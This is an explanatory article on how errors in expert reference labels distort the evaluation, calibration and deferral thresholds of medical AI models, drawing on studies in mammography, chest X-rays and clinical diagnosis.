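A model can become more accurate than the labels it learned from. In *Who Said What* (2018), Guan, Gulshan and colleagues trained a small network to read handwritten digits after replacing some of the training labels with random wrong ones. With correct labels, the network misread 1.01% of new digits. With half the labels wrong, it misread 2.29%, and with 80% wrong, 8.23%. Even at 80%, the correct label was the most common one for images of each digit, at 20% compared with about 9% for each of the nine wrong labels.

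Training on mostly wrong labels requires a much larger training set. The researchers calculated that 60,000 labels, 80% of them wrong, hold about as much information as 1,148 correct ones, and in practice training on about 1,000 correct labels gave similar results.

Guan and colleagues say that a network can become more accurate than its teacher, provided the teacher's errors are random. If a labeller had called every 7 with a crossbar a 1, the network would have learned to do the same, and its mistakes would have matched that person's test labels and been scored as correct.

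They also worked with real doctors' grades of diabetic retinopathy. The doctors agreed with one another on only 55.4% of images, and with their own earlier grades on 70.7%, so some of their errors would probably average out. The researchers trained a network to predict each doctor's opinion separately, then gave more weight to the more useful predictions. The error rate across the five grades, measured against grades adjudicated by three retina specialists, fell from 23.8% to 20.6%. But the network also learns to predict any mistake that all the doctors make.

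In *Can Machine Learning Be Better than Biased Readers?*, Hibi, Zhu and Tyrrell (2023) trained networks on 1,000 chest X-rays of children, half of them with pneumonia. They simulated biased readers by adding only false positives or only false negatives to the labels, and also tested random errors. As the errors increased, an ordinary network's AUC fell from 79% to 65%. A training method that penalises the network for treating two altered copies of an image differently kept the AUC between 75% and 84%. One-sided errors did about as much harm as random ones.

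However, the researchers chose at random which X-rays to mislabel, so even their "biased" readers did not find particular kinds of X-ray hard. They did not simulate a bias shared by all readers, but they expect it would make training appear successful and correction nearly impossible without an outside test set.

### When one test's errors follow the reference

Independent label errors distort a model's measured accuracy but not its rank. With labels that are 90% accurate, the 97%-accurate model scores 87.6% and a second expert who is 90% accurate scores 82%. The gap shrinks from 7 points to 5.6, but the model stays ahead. This suggests checking whether the model agrees with one expert's labels more often than another expert does.

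*A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* (Menten and Lesaffre, 2015) simulated such comparisons between two diagnostic tests. An imperfect reference usually caused limited bias in the difference between the tests' sensitivities or specificities. The bias was strong only when one test's errors closely followed the reference's errors and the other's did not. Odds ratios, however, were biased even when the errors were unrelated. In the example above, the model's odds of being right are 3.6 times the second expert's, but appear only 1.6 times as high when measured against the labels.

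Their real data, on two blood tests for the parasitic disease visceral leishmaniasis, show the same pattern. Treating microscopy of tissue samples as perfect gave specificities of 78.3% and 81.5% for the tests. Allowing for errors in the microscopy raised these estimates to 91.0% and 94.1%, but hardly changed the gap between the two tests.

A diagnostic model can easily look better than an outside radiologist because its errors follow those in the test labels more closely. This may happen if the model learned from one hospital's radiologists and the same group labelled the test cases. The bias can also run the other way if the outsider shares habits with those radiologists that the model never learned.

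*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) compared GPT-4.1's ratings of how well clinicians had taken patients' histories with physicians' ratings. GPT-4.1 came within one point of a physician's rating 87.0% of the time, while two physicians were that close 77.8% of the time. The model may have been the better judge, or it may have agreed more often only because its ratings stayed near the middle of the scale. On the simpler question of whether an error was present, the model's advantage was small, with a kappa of 0.283 between the model and physicians and 0.260 between physicians.

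### How often models and doctors miss the same cases

Measuring how often a model and experts make the same errors requires labels that come from neither. In *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 454 women who developed pathologist-confirmed cancer in the second breast. On the same mammograms, a commercial AI system missed 183 of the cancers and radiologists missed 211. They missed 145 of the same cancers, compared with about 85 expected if their errors had been independent.

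Some of these cancers did not show on the mammogram, and doctors found them with ultrasound or MRI. That explains part of the overlap, but a developer who used the radiologists' readings as labels would still count the system's misses on all 145 women as correct answers.

Other mammography studies also suggest that AI systems and radiologists often miss the same cancers. In Bernstein and colleagues' data, an AI system set to clear low-risk scans would have cleared 82 of the 148 cancers that radiologists missed. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (2026) found that the AI tool had marked the right place in only three of 18 interval cancers. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (2025) found that human readers had a median error rate of 62.6% on the 13 malignant lesions that an AI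 system failed to locate.

In one small study, *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* (2026), an algorithm did badly on seven of 30 cases and most radiologists did badly on six, with only one case in common. If their errors were independent, they would share slightly more than one case on average. The result is consistent with independence, but 30 cases are too few to rule out a substantial tendency to err on the same cases.

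A model can make the same errors as experts without copying them. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same software. Across a million tests, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder than others, and a faint tumour is hard for both a person and a network to detect.

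A model's errors can overlap more with a doctor's when either sees the other's opinion. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial in which a language model gave its diagnoses either before or after the clinician. The model's diagnoses included all of the clinician's in 3% of cases when it answered first and in 48% when it answered second. Developers who want independent errors therefore have to keep the clinician's opinion out of the model's input and hide the model's answer from the people making the labels.

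### A test that needs only expert labels

Third-view methods estimate each reader's error rates. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, don't need those rates. They put an upper limit on the experts' average accuracy and a lower limit on the model's accuracy. If the model's lower limit is above the experts' upper limit, the model has passed the average expert.

How often two experts agree sets an upper limit on their accuracy. They agree whenever both are right, so their agreement rate is at least the chance that both are right. That chance is at least the product of their accuracies, provided that one expert being right never makes the other less likely to be right. If the two experts are equally accurate, their accuracy is therefore at most the square root of their agreement rate.

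A model's agreement with a reference label, such as the experts' majority vote, is a lower limit on the model's accuracy if, when the reference is wrong, the model is more likely to be right than to repeat the mistake. Both measures include the cases where the model and the reference are right. Agreement also includes the cases where they give the same wrong answer, while accuracy also includes the cases where only the model is right.

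If three experts are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, any two of them agree on 82% of cases. The square root of 0.82 is about 0.906, so their average accuracy can't be above 90.6%. Their majority vote is right 97.2% of the time. The 97% model agrees with the vote on 94.4% of cases, which is above the 90.6% limit, so it passes. It agrees with a single expert's labels on only 87.6% of cases, so it fails against those labels even though its accuracy is unchanged.

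The 90.6% limit is an approximation that Xu and colleagues prefer because it is usually closer to the experts' real accuracy. Their proven limit also includes each expert's perfect agreement with themselves, which raises it to 93.8% with three experts. The model still exceeds this limit, but by less than a percentage point.

A small lead takes many cases to confirm. By their formula, showing with 95% confidence that a score of 94.4% beats the approximate limit requires about 3,000 cases, each read by all three experts. On one language task with 1,821 test sentences, a model beat the limit by 3.2 points, but the guaranteed confidence was only 62%.

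Xu and colleagues checked their two assumptions on pictures of coloured shapes, where they knew the right answers and crowd workers supplied the labels, and both assumptions held. When they then applied the test to ordinary language tasks, several models passed, but nobody knows the true answers to those tasks. They advise anyone using the method to collect a small set of true labels and check the assumptions first.

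### How shared errors break the test

In an invented set of 1,000 scans on which a worse model passes, all three experts are right on 800 scans, exactly one is wrong on 100, and two are wrong on the other 100. If the errors are spread evenly among the experts, each is wrong on 100 scans and is therefore 90% accurate. Any two of them agree on 86.7% of scans, so the strict limit on their accuracy is 95.5%.

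The majority vote is wrong on the 100 scans that two experts misread. Suppose a model makes the same mistake on all of those and gets 40 other scans wrong. It agrees with the vote on 960 scans, or 96%, and passes even the strict test. Its true accuracy is 86%, four percentage points below the average expert's.

The experts' limit held, since 90% is below 95.5%. The model's limit failed because the model was never right when the vote was wrong. For yes/no labels, the test works only if the model is right in more than half of those cases. In mammography, the system that Jung and colleagues tested caught only 31% of the cancers that radiologists missed. A complete check would also count the radiologists' false alarms, where a model may do better, but we can't assume that a model meets the condition when it repeats most of its labellers' misses.

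Errors that the experts share with one another make the test harder to pass. If all three always made the same mistakes, they would agree on every case, so the limit would be 100% and no model could pass, however good. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a model is worse than the experts.

### Cases on which the experts agree

Sorting cases by how much the experts agree can expose a weak model that looks strong on average. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* does this with 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled for several findings. The researchers compared GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 with three other radiologists, using the majority vote of the first five as the correct answer.

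The table shows accuracy at spotting support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers.

| Votes for the majority answer | X-rays | Radiologists | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 60% |
| 4 of 5 | 105 | 90% | 77% | 76% |
| 5 of 5 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 72% |

The models trailed the radiologists by 5 to 7 points where the five had split three to two, compared with 26 points where all five agreed. The researchers explain the smaller gap by noting that if three of five radiologists say yes, another radiologist has about a 60% chance of saying yes, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

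For an enlarged heart, Gemini 3 scored almost as well as the radiologists across all 500 X-rays, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.66 against their 0.68. On the 162 unanimous X-rays, it scored 0.35 and they scored 0.70, but this comparison is unreliable because only about six of those X-rays were positive.

If five experts err independently 10% of the time, only about one in 59,000 of their unanimous labels is wrong. A model that does much worse than other radiologists on unanimous cases has almost certainly not passed them. Unanimous cases are much less useful for showing that a model has passed. The other radiologists score 98% on them, so a better model can gain at most two points. A model's extra skill should mostly show on contested cases, where the majority label is least reliable. And if all five radiologists miss the same faint sign, their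 label is unanimous but wrong.

### Auditing a benchmark

Developers often compare language models on medical benchmarks, whose reference answers can also be wrong. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* audited MedCalc-Bench, the test of clinical calculations mentioned earlier. GPT-4 had extracted the facts from each patient's notes and scripts had computed the scores, so the reference answers did not come from physicians. One script added the three parts of a coma score, 3, 4 and 5, and got 16 instead of 12.

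The researchers first had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, check each of the 1,047 test answers five times. At least four of the five checks found a likely error in 279 answers (26.6%). They then had Gemini work out every answer without seeing the original. This put 286 answers in doubt, because the new answer differed too much from the original or the notes did not contain enough information to work one out.

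Three physicians divided up 50 of the cases with the largest disagreements and worked out the answers themselves. Their answers matched the new labels in 37 cases and the original labels in 10. This is good evidence that most of the disputed labels were wrong, but the check did not cover the 761 undisputed labels. The researchers assumed those were correct when they estimated that 19.8% of the original labels were wrong.

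An error that GPT-4 and Gemini both made would be among those 761. Shared errors are a realistic worry because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two language models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, and that this happens more with more accurate models. Using one language model to check another's labels is cheap, but it mainly finds errors the two don't share.

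### Why re-checking only the disagreements favours the model

The same problem arises when experts do the re-checking. If they re-check only the cases where the model and the label disagree, the model's measured accuracy can rise but never fall. The size of this advantage depends on how many errors the model and the labels share.

Suppose the labels for 1,000 cases contain 100 errors, the model also makes 100 errors, and both are wrong on 50 of the same cases. A perfect panel reviews the 100 cases where the model and label disagree, and finds the model right in 50 and the label right in the other 50. After the panel corrects the 50 wrong labels, the model agrees with 950 labels and appears to be 95% accurate, but its true accuracy is still 90%. The extra five points come from the 50 cases in which both were wrong, which nobody reviewed.

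A doctor who is also 90% accurate, but whose mistakes are independent of the remaining label errors, would score 86% against the corrected labels. The model would then appear nine points more accurate than the doctor, even though the two are equally accurate.

The panel can correct this by also reviewing a random sample of the agreements, as the FDA recommends. In this example, 50 of the 900 agreements are wrong, so a sample of 200 would contain about 11 errors. Scaling this up to all 900 agreements would bring the model's estimated accuracy back to about 90%, but only if the panel has evidence that the model and the first labeller lacked.

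### Language models and physicians

The most useful comparisons between language models and physicians use reference labels that don't depend on a physician's opinion of the same case. *Clinical Performance Tradeoffs of ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking (OpenAI) Compared with Radiologist Interpretation* (2026) used biopsies of 100 breast lesions, 61 of them cancers. ChatGPT-5.2 detected 95.1% of the cancers, and the radiologists detected 82.0%. But ChatGPT-5.2 also flagged 35 of the 39 benign lesions as suspicious, while the radiologists flagged 17. Since it flagged 93 lesions in total, choosing 93 at random would have caught about as many cancers. Overall, the radiologists classified 72% of the lesions correctly, and ChatGPT-5.2 classified 62% correctly.

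Language models do better on written cases. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with five models, including GPT-4, on 2,133 cases. The diagnosis counted as correct was the case author's, which a panel had vetted. Four of the five models did better than the average physician. Physicians listed the correct diagnosis 51% of the time overall, and still did so 30 to 38% of the time in cases that a given model had missed. The lower rate in those cases means that physicians and models found many of the same cases hard.

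More recent models have a larger lead over physicians. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) tested a company's own clinical system, four general models and eight physicians on 150 invented primary-care consultations. The company's system put the intended diagnosis first in 82.0% of cases, Kimi K3 in 78.7%, Claude Opus 5 in 74.0% and the physicians in 57.0%.

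All five AI systems were wrong in eight cases, and in seven of those, every physician who saw the case was wrong too. If errors were independent, the physicians' average error rate of 43% would produce at most three or four such cases. The cases may have been hard for everybody, or the intended diagnosis may have fit the symptoms poorly, in which case the reference was wrong and everyone else may have been right. Finding out which would require re-examining the eight cases.

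In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on 36 of 40 cases. In 17 cases, most of the senior physicians were wrong, and the model was right on 13 of those. This is the opposite of the mammography result, where the model repeated the experts' errors. The difference is plausible because a physician may miss a rare disease for lack of knowledge that a language model has, while neither a person nor a model can see a tumour that doesn't show on a mammogram. However, most of the senior physicians were also wrong on all four cases that the model missed.

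Cases that the physician and the model both get wrong also distort a label-based test less for open-ended diagnoses than for yes/no questions. If the physician's label is lupus, the model's answer is Lyme disease and the patient has neither, the test still correctly marks the model wrong. When both are wrong, the test marks the model right only if they give the same diagnosis.

### What accuracy leaves unknown about calibration

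None of these accuracy figures measures whether a model's confidence is right. Two models can each be right on 97% of cases while one always gives 97% confidence and the other always gives 99.9%. The second model's error rate is 3%, which is 30 times the 0.1% implied by its confidence.

Applying the test by Xu and colleagues separately to each level of confidence could show that a model is underconfident, but not that it is overconfident. Suppose a model states 90% confidence for a group of cases and agrees with the majority vote on 94.4% of them. If the test's assumption holds within that group, the model's accuracy is at least 94.4%, so it is underconfident. If the model states 99% confidence instead, with the same agreement rate, it could be 99% accurate and perfectly calibrated, or 95% accurate and overconfident. The labels therefore can't show whether the highest confidence scores are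 justified, and those scores matter most for letting a model decide alone.

A model may also give different scores to the cases in which it outperforms its experts than to the rest. The system that Jung and colleagues studied gives each mammogram an abnormality score from 0 to 100, which is not a probability. Its median score was 80.9 for cancers that radiologists also found and 33.4 for cancers that only the system found. The study can't show what risk a score of 33 corresponds to, because the researchers selected one woman without a recurrence for every woman with cancer.

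### What would settle the question

The direct test proposed for the third view compares several experts' independent readings with biopsies and follow-up. It would also settle this question if researchers recorded the model's answer and stated confidence for each case. The model must not change during the study, the experts should not see its answers, and it should not be given theirs. The cases should again include a random share of those that everyone called healthy.

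Amoei and colleagues propose that, before adopting a language model, each hospital count the cases in which the clinician and the model are both right, only the clinician is wrong, only the model is wrong, and both are wrong. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, the clinician errs in 9.5% and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but in the example both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as often. The researchers know of no published count of this kind for unaided clinicians and a fixed language model on a hospital's own cases.

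An audit of shared errors needs many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if its shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected from independent errors. At the error rates in their example, a model with truly independent errors would pass convincingly in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits with 20,000.

Checking the assumption behind Xu and colleagues' test takes fewer cases. If the model is right in 60% of the cases that the majority gets wrong, about 100 such cases would put that figure two standard errors above 50%. If the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time, finding 100 such cases means establishing the truth for about 3,500 patients. Data from the same patients would also show how often the model is right at each level of confidence, including when it disagrees with the experts.

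## How the choice of reference changes deferral

Errors in reference labels matter most to patients when they change whether the model or a clinician makes a decision. A model calibrated to faulty labels may defer cases it would have got right, or clear patients whom a clinician should have seen. How often this happens depends on the deferral rule.

### Two rules for deferring

The simplest deferral rule dates to C. K. Chow's work in 1970. It assigns a fixed penalty to every referral, and the model defers a case when the expected penalty for error is higher. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) explain in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that if the referral penalty is a fraction *c* of the error penalty, the model should answer only when its confidence is at least 1 − *c*. For example, if the referral penalty is a twentieth of the error penalty, the model needs at least 95%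 confidence to answer.

In medicine, missing a disease is usually worse than a false alarm, so a deferral system needs two thresholds. Suppose a missed cancer is 50 times as bad as a referral, and a false alarm is 20 times as bad. The model should then clear patients whose risk is below 2%, recall those whose risk is 95% or more, and refer everyone in between.

Chow's rule ignores how accurate the clinician is. Mozannar and Sontag prove that a system makes the fewest errors if it defers whenever the clinician is at least as likely as the model to be right on that kind of case. Suppose the model is 80% confident about a group of scans and radiologists get 70% of them right. Chow's rule with a 95% threshold refers these scans, while Mozannar and Sontag's rule leaves them to the model. If the model is 96% confident but radiologists, who can also see the patient's history, get 99% right, Chow's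 rule leaves the scans to the model and Mozannar and Sontag's rule refers them. A hospital that wants to save clinicians' time can add a penalty for each referral, so that the system defers only when the clinician is better by a set margin.

Both rules need a reference to show how often the model is right. The fuller rule also needs one for the clinician.

### Thresholds that no patient can reach

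When the true frequency is *m*, the labels of the hypothetical expert from the earlier calculations, with *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.90, give a frequency of 0.05 + 0.85*m*. Suppose a developer recalibrates an accurate model to this expert's labels and keeps the thresholds of 2% and 95%.

| True risk | Recalibrated score | Decision on the true risk | Decision on the recalibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
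| 0% | 5% | Clear | Refer |
| 1% | 5.85% | Clear | Refer |
| 50% | 47.5% | Refer | Refer |
| 95% | 85.75% | Recall | Refer |
| 100% | 90% | Recall | Refer |

No recalibrated score can fall below 5% or rise above 90%, so no patient ever meets either threshold and clinicians get every case.

This mistake is unsafe here because the expert errs more often than the model. On the earlier example's 20,000 scans, correctly scored at 99% or 1%, the model alone would miss 100 ill patients and raise 100 false alarms. The expert, reading all the scans, would miss 1,000 ill patients and raise 500 false alarms.

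The thresholds still shift when they are less demanding. If the developer clears patients whose predicted risk is below 10% and recalls those above 80%, the recalibrated model clears only patients whose true risk is below 5.9% and recalls only those above 88.2%.

A developer who knows *a* and *b* can restore the right decisions by moving the original thresholds to 6.7% and 85.75%. But if *a* is really 0.04, a labelled frequency of 6.7% corresponds to a true risk of 3.1%, so the model clears some patients whose risk is more than 1.5 times the intended limit.

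### Setting thresholds by workload

Many developers choose a threshold by how many cases it selects. Calibrating to labels with constant error rates changes the scores but not their order, so a programme that clears the lowest-scoring 60% of scans clears the same scans whether its scores are calibrated to the truth or to the labels.

The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* describes a 2023 study in which researchers chose one threshold in advance to exclude about half of all examinations, and another to produce as many consensus meetings as ordinary double reading. Kelly and colleagues used the recall rate to reset their thresholds during the live test because they did not yet know which women had cancer. They aimed to keep the model's recall rate within 2 percentage points of the first reader's, but succeeded at only one of the two services.

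A workload threshold needs monitoring, because the same score can select a different share of patients when equipment changes. In the part of the study that used past mammograms, the model would have recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer machine and 6.3% of those scanned on an older one from the same manufacturer. A programme that clears 60% of scans also needs a reference to determine how many cancers were among them.

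Uneven expert errors can also make a workload threshold select the wrong patients. Suppose that 4% of 5,000 women with dense breasts have cancer and experts find only 30% of these cancers, while 2% of another 5,000 women have cancer and experts find 90%. If experts also label 5% of the cancer-free women in each group as having cancer (*a* = 0.05), the labelled frequencies are 6.0% and 6.7%. A programme that clears the lower-scoring half would clear the women with dense breasts and miss 200 cancers, whereas clearing the other half would miss 100.

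Differences in *a* can do even more harm, because almost everyone in a low-risk group is healthy. With *b* at 0.90, a group with a 3% risk and an *a* of 0.02 has a labelled frequency of 4.6%, while a group with a 1% risk and an *a* of 0.08 has a labelled frequency of 8.8%. The programme would therefore clear the first group before the second, even though its risk is three times as high.

### When the clinician's own reading is the label

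The fuller rule has another weakness if the clinician who takes the referred cases also helped label them. Suppose a clinician is right on 90% of a group of yes/no cases, a model is right on 93%, and all errors are independent. The table shows how accurate each appears against different references, including a majority vote of three clinicians who are each right 90% of the time.

| Reference label | Clinician | Model | The rule's choice |
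|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 90% | 93% | Model |
| The same clinician's reading | 100% | 84.4% | Clinician |
| Another clinician's reading | 82% | 84.4% | Model |
| A majority vote that includes this clinician | 91% | 90.6% | Clinician |

When clinicians are scored against their own readings, they appear faultless, and the rule defers to them on every case where the model might disagree. Here, even casting one of the three votes that decide the reference label is enough to make the less accurate clinician look better than the model.

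*Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2022) studies systems in which the same fallible people label the training data and decide the referred cases. Its main example is a company that automates part of its hiring with help from its own employees. The system learns which experts to rely on by rewarding those whose answers match the combined answer, so it rewards experts for sharing the majority's mistakes.

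In the paper's simplest model, every expert is always right about one group of cases and guesses on the other. In medicine, the two groups might be women with dense breasts and everyone else. If 80% of the experts guess on the first group and 20% on the second, a randomly chosen expert is right 60% of the time on the first group and 90% on the second. The paper proves that further training on the system's own answers doesn't narrow this gap.

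Their remedy is to start with some knowledge of which experts suit which cases and use it to assign the early cases. A hospital could send scans of dense breasts to the radiologists who read them best, but it would need biopsies or follow-up to find out who those radiologists are.

### CoDoC: fitting the rule to biopsies and follow-up

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, applied the fuller rule to finished diagnostic models. For each past case, their system, CoDoC, learns from the model's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's interpretation, and whether the patient had the disease according to a biopsy or other follow-up (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023, *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*). It doesn't need the images or access to the model's inner workings.

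CoDoC groups patients by whether they are ill and whether the clinician was right, then estimates the distribution of the model's scores in each of the four groups. It uses these distributions to calculate the clinician's advantage over the model at each score. The user chooses how much weight to give sensitivity relative to specificity. CoDoC then defers to the clinician at the scores where the clinician has the advantage. In the simplest case, these scores form a band in the middle, and the model clears patients below it and recalls those above it.

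When the past cases include few cancers, many bands perform equally well on them, and a developer has no good way to choose. CoDoC therefore smooths the four distributions before comparing the model and the clinician. Smoothing made almost no difference on large datasets, but on a US dataset with only 26 cancers for fitting, it worked better than searching for the best thresholds directly.

CoDoC learns how often the model and the clinician are right at each score, so the scores don't have to be calibrated probabilities. But its deferral rule depends heavily on the record of who was ill. If the clinician's interpretation replaced that record, the clinician would always count as right, and CoDoC would find no score at which the model did better.

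The main test used 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had biopsy-confirmed breast cancer within 39 months of the scan.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers, with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| The model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |

CoDoC referred its uncertain cases to the usual two readers. Dvijotham and colleagues report that it produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading at the same false-negative rate and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%, from 2.1 readings per woman to 0.7. (The specificities in the table imply a fall in false positives closer to 20%.)

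The researchers also tested CoDoC on chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka, with a genetic test for tuberculosis as the reference. It reduced false positives by 5 to 15% for three of five commercial AI systems without lowering sensitivity. Deferral did not help the other two systems, which were much better than the radiologists. To check that CoDoC was not the cause, the researchers allowed it up to ten separate deferral bands and fitted them directly to the test cases, which gave almost no improvement. If the radiologists' readings had been the reference, the rule would have favoured deferring cases from these two systems to radiologists as well.

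The choice of reference probably also affected one of the American results. In the dataset with 26 cancers for fitting, a cancer counted only if a biopsy confirmed it within 120 days. The radiologists' sensitivity was 96.7%, compared with 62.7% for the first British reader over 39 months. The American radiologists recalled more women, which explains some of the difference, but a cancer that a radiologist misses seldom leads to a biopsy within four months. The researchers could not improve on this sensitivity because it was already high. Longer follow-up might have revealed more cancers to find.

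A hospital might not need many cases with a good reference to fit such a rule. At another American screening centre, whose patients the model had not trained on, CoDoC improved on both the model and the clinician after being fitted to 40 local cases.

All these results come from simulations using past cases. The researchers assumed that clinicians would read the referred cases as they had in routine practice, but a radiologist who knows that only difficult scans remain may read them differently. Dvijotham and Cemgil describe the work as purely theoretical and call for tests of how clinicians interact with the system.

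### Decision referral in German screening

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) describes a simpler design called decision referral. A model clears mammograms that score below a lower threshold and flags those above an upper one, and a radiologist decides the rest. The researchers set the lower threshold so that 97% of cancers scored above it, and the upper one so that 98% of normal scans scored below it. They tested the design on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two screening sites whose data they had not used to develop the model.

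The model alone did worse than a single radiologist, with a sensitivity of 84.6% against 87.2% and a specificity of 91.3% against 93.4%. Decision referral did better than either, with a sensitivity of 89.8% and a specificity of 94.3%, and cleared 63.0% of examinations without a radiologist. At some other thresholds, it cleared up to 73.8%.

These percentages are based only on cancers that the German programme's double reading had found, so double reading has a sensitivity of 100% by definition. The test could show that the model catches a cancer that one reader missed, but not one that both missed. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence* compares six studies, of which two counted only cancers found at screening and four also counted interval cancers from 12 or 24 months of follow-up.

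Because of the omission, the lower threshold can clear more cancers than it appears to. Suppose double reading finds 70 of every 100 cancers. The threshold clears 3% of those, or about two. If it also clears 55% of the other 30, as a similar threshold did for missed cancers in Bernstein and colleagues' data, it clears about 19 in total. Double reading would have missed the additional 17 too, so clearing them leaves screening no worse than it is now. But a woman with a clear result wants to know her own risk, and a score calibrated to cancers found at screening would understate it by a factor of about nine.

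The German programme later used decision referral in routine screening in the PRAIM study, which included 461,818 women (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Radiologists chose whether to use the AI system, which tagged some scans as normal and warned them if they were about to classify a highly suspicious one as normal. The developers had set the thresholds based on workload, so that the system would tag about 60% of scans as normal and give a warning on 1.5%.

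Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, after adjustment for which scans they chose to read with AI. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. Warnings that radiologists accepted led to 204 cancer diagnoses. These gains could still reflect differences between the groups, since the study was not randomised.

Radiologists in PRAIM still read the scans tagged as normal, so the study didn't test full deferral. The researchers calculated that leaving those scans unread would have cut the reading workload by 56.7% and the recall rate by 15.0%, while detection would have stayed 16.7% higher than without AI. This calculation counts only the cancers that radiologists found among the tagged scans. They found 1.3 per 10,000 tagged scans when at least one of them used the AI system, and 2.3 per 10,000 when neither did. The two sets of scans may have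 differed, but radiologists also read tagged scans faster than others and may have looked less carefully. If so, the tag makes these scans look safer by reducing the number of cancers found in them. Interval cancers over the following two to three years will be a better check.

Other live studies test parts of the same idea. The British study in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* uses AI only to catch missed cancers. If the readers clear a woman but the AI tool would recall her, senior readers look at the scan again. The original readers never see the tool's output, so it can't influence their decisions. The prospective study described at the start goes further than PRAIM because radiologists never saw the low-risk scans.

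### Lists of diagnoses fitted to wrong labels

Label errors also affect conformal prediction, the method described earlier that lists possible diagnoses. A hospital could accept the model's diagnosis when the list has one entry and refer the patient when it has more. Label errors that lengthen the lists would then lead to more referrals.

Random label errors usually lengthen the lists of possible answers. If 5% of labels are wrong and the lists never contain the wrong answers, they must include 94.7% of the correct labels to include 90% of all labels. In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) simulated a task with ten possible answers and replaced 5% of labels at random. Lists with a 90% target contained the truth about 94% of the time. They also used real labels from one person per photograph, and about 5% of these labels differed from the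 majority vote of some 50 people. The lists became longer and contained the majority's answer 93% of the time.

Einbinder and colleagues prove that coverage stays at or above the target if the label errors are random and the model ranks the possible answers correctly. In their simulations, coverage fell below the target when annotators mistook the rarest class for the most common one. They conclude that correcting for label errors is unnecessary except in pathological cases, but they also say that this type of error is not uncommon in medicine, where annotators may record rare abnormal cases as normal. A developer of a screening model therefore can't assume that correction is unnecessary.

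*Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (Sesia, Wang and Tong, 2024) shows what determines whether coverage falls above or below the target. For a given diagnosis, the paper compares the share of patients whose lists include it among those who truly have it with the same share among those labelled with it. It proves that coverage differs from the target by the average of the first share minus the second, apart from a small term that shrinks as the number of cases grows.

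Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 patients have cancer and the expert again has *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.90. The expert labels 5,850 patients as having cancer, but 4,950 of them are healthy. For 90% of the 5,850 to have cancer on their lists, the cutoff must put it on the lists of at least 4,365 of these healthy patients, or 88% of them. With constant error rates, the mislabeled patients are typical of all healthy patients, so cancer appears on the lists of at least about 88% of healthy patients. Almost every patient who has cancer gets a list that includes it, but the model can rule out cancer for at most about 12% of healthy patients.

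Suppose that 70 of 100 cancers are obvious and 30 are faint, and that the expert labels all the obvious ones correctly and misses all the faint ones. A cutoff that includes 90% of the labelled cancers includes 63 of the 70 obvious ones. If the model gives the faint cancers lower scores, the cutoff may include none of them, in which case it covers only 63% of all cancers. The model could then clear the patients whose cancers the expert missed.

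Sesia and colleagues also developed a method to correct the cutoff. On photographs with imperfect labels, it produced shorter lists that still met the 90% target. But the method assumes that the chance of a label error depends only on the true diagnosis, so it could help in the first example but not the second.

### One system fitted to two references

Dvijotham and colleagues fitted CoDoC to biopsies, follow-up and a laboratory test, and Leibig and colleagues set their thresholds on cancers found at screening. Fitting the same system to two references and comparing the results would show which reference serves patients better, but neither team did this.

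A first comparison would need no new patients. Dvijotham and colleagues planned to publish the model's score, the clinicians' opinion and the true outcome for each case. Researchers could fit CoDoC once to the outcomes and once to the decisions of the two original readers, then count how many women each version refers and how many cancers it misses over 39 months. Labels from a separate panel would test expert consensus more fairly, since the clinicians who take the referred cases would not have helped to make those labels.

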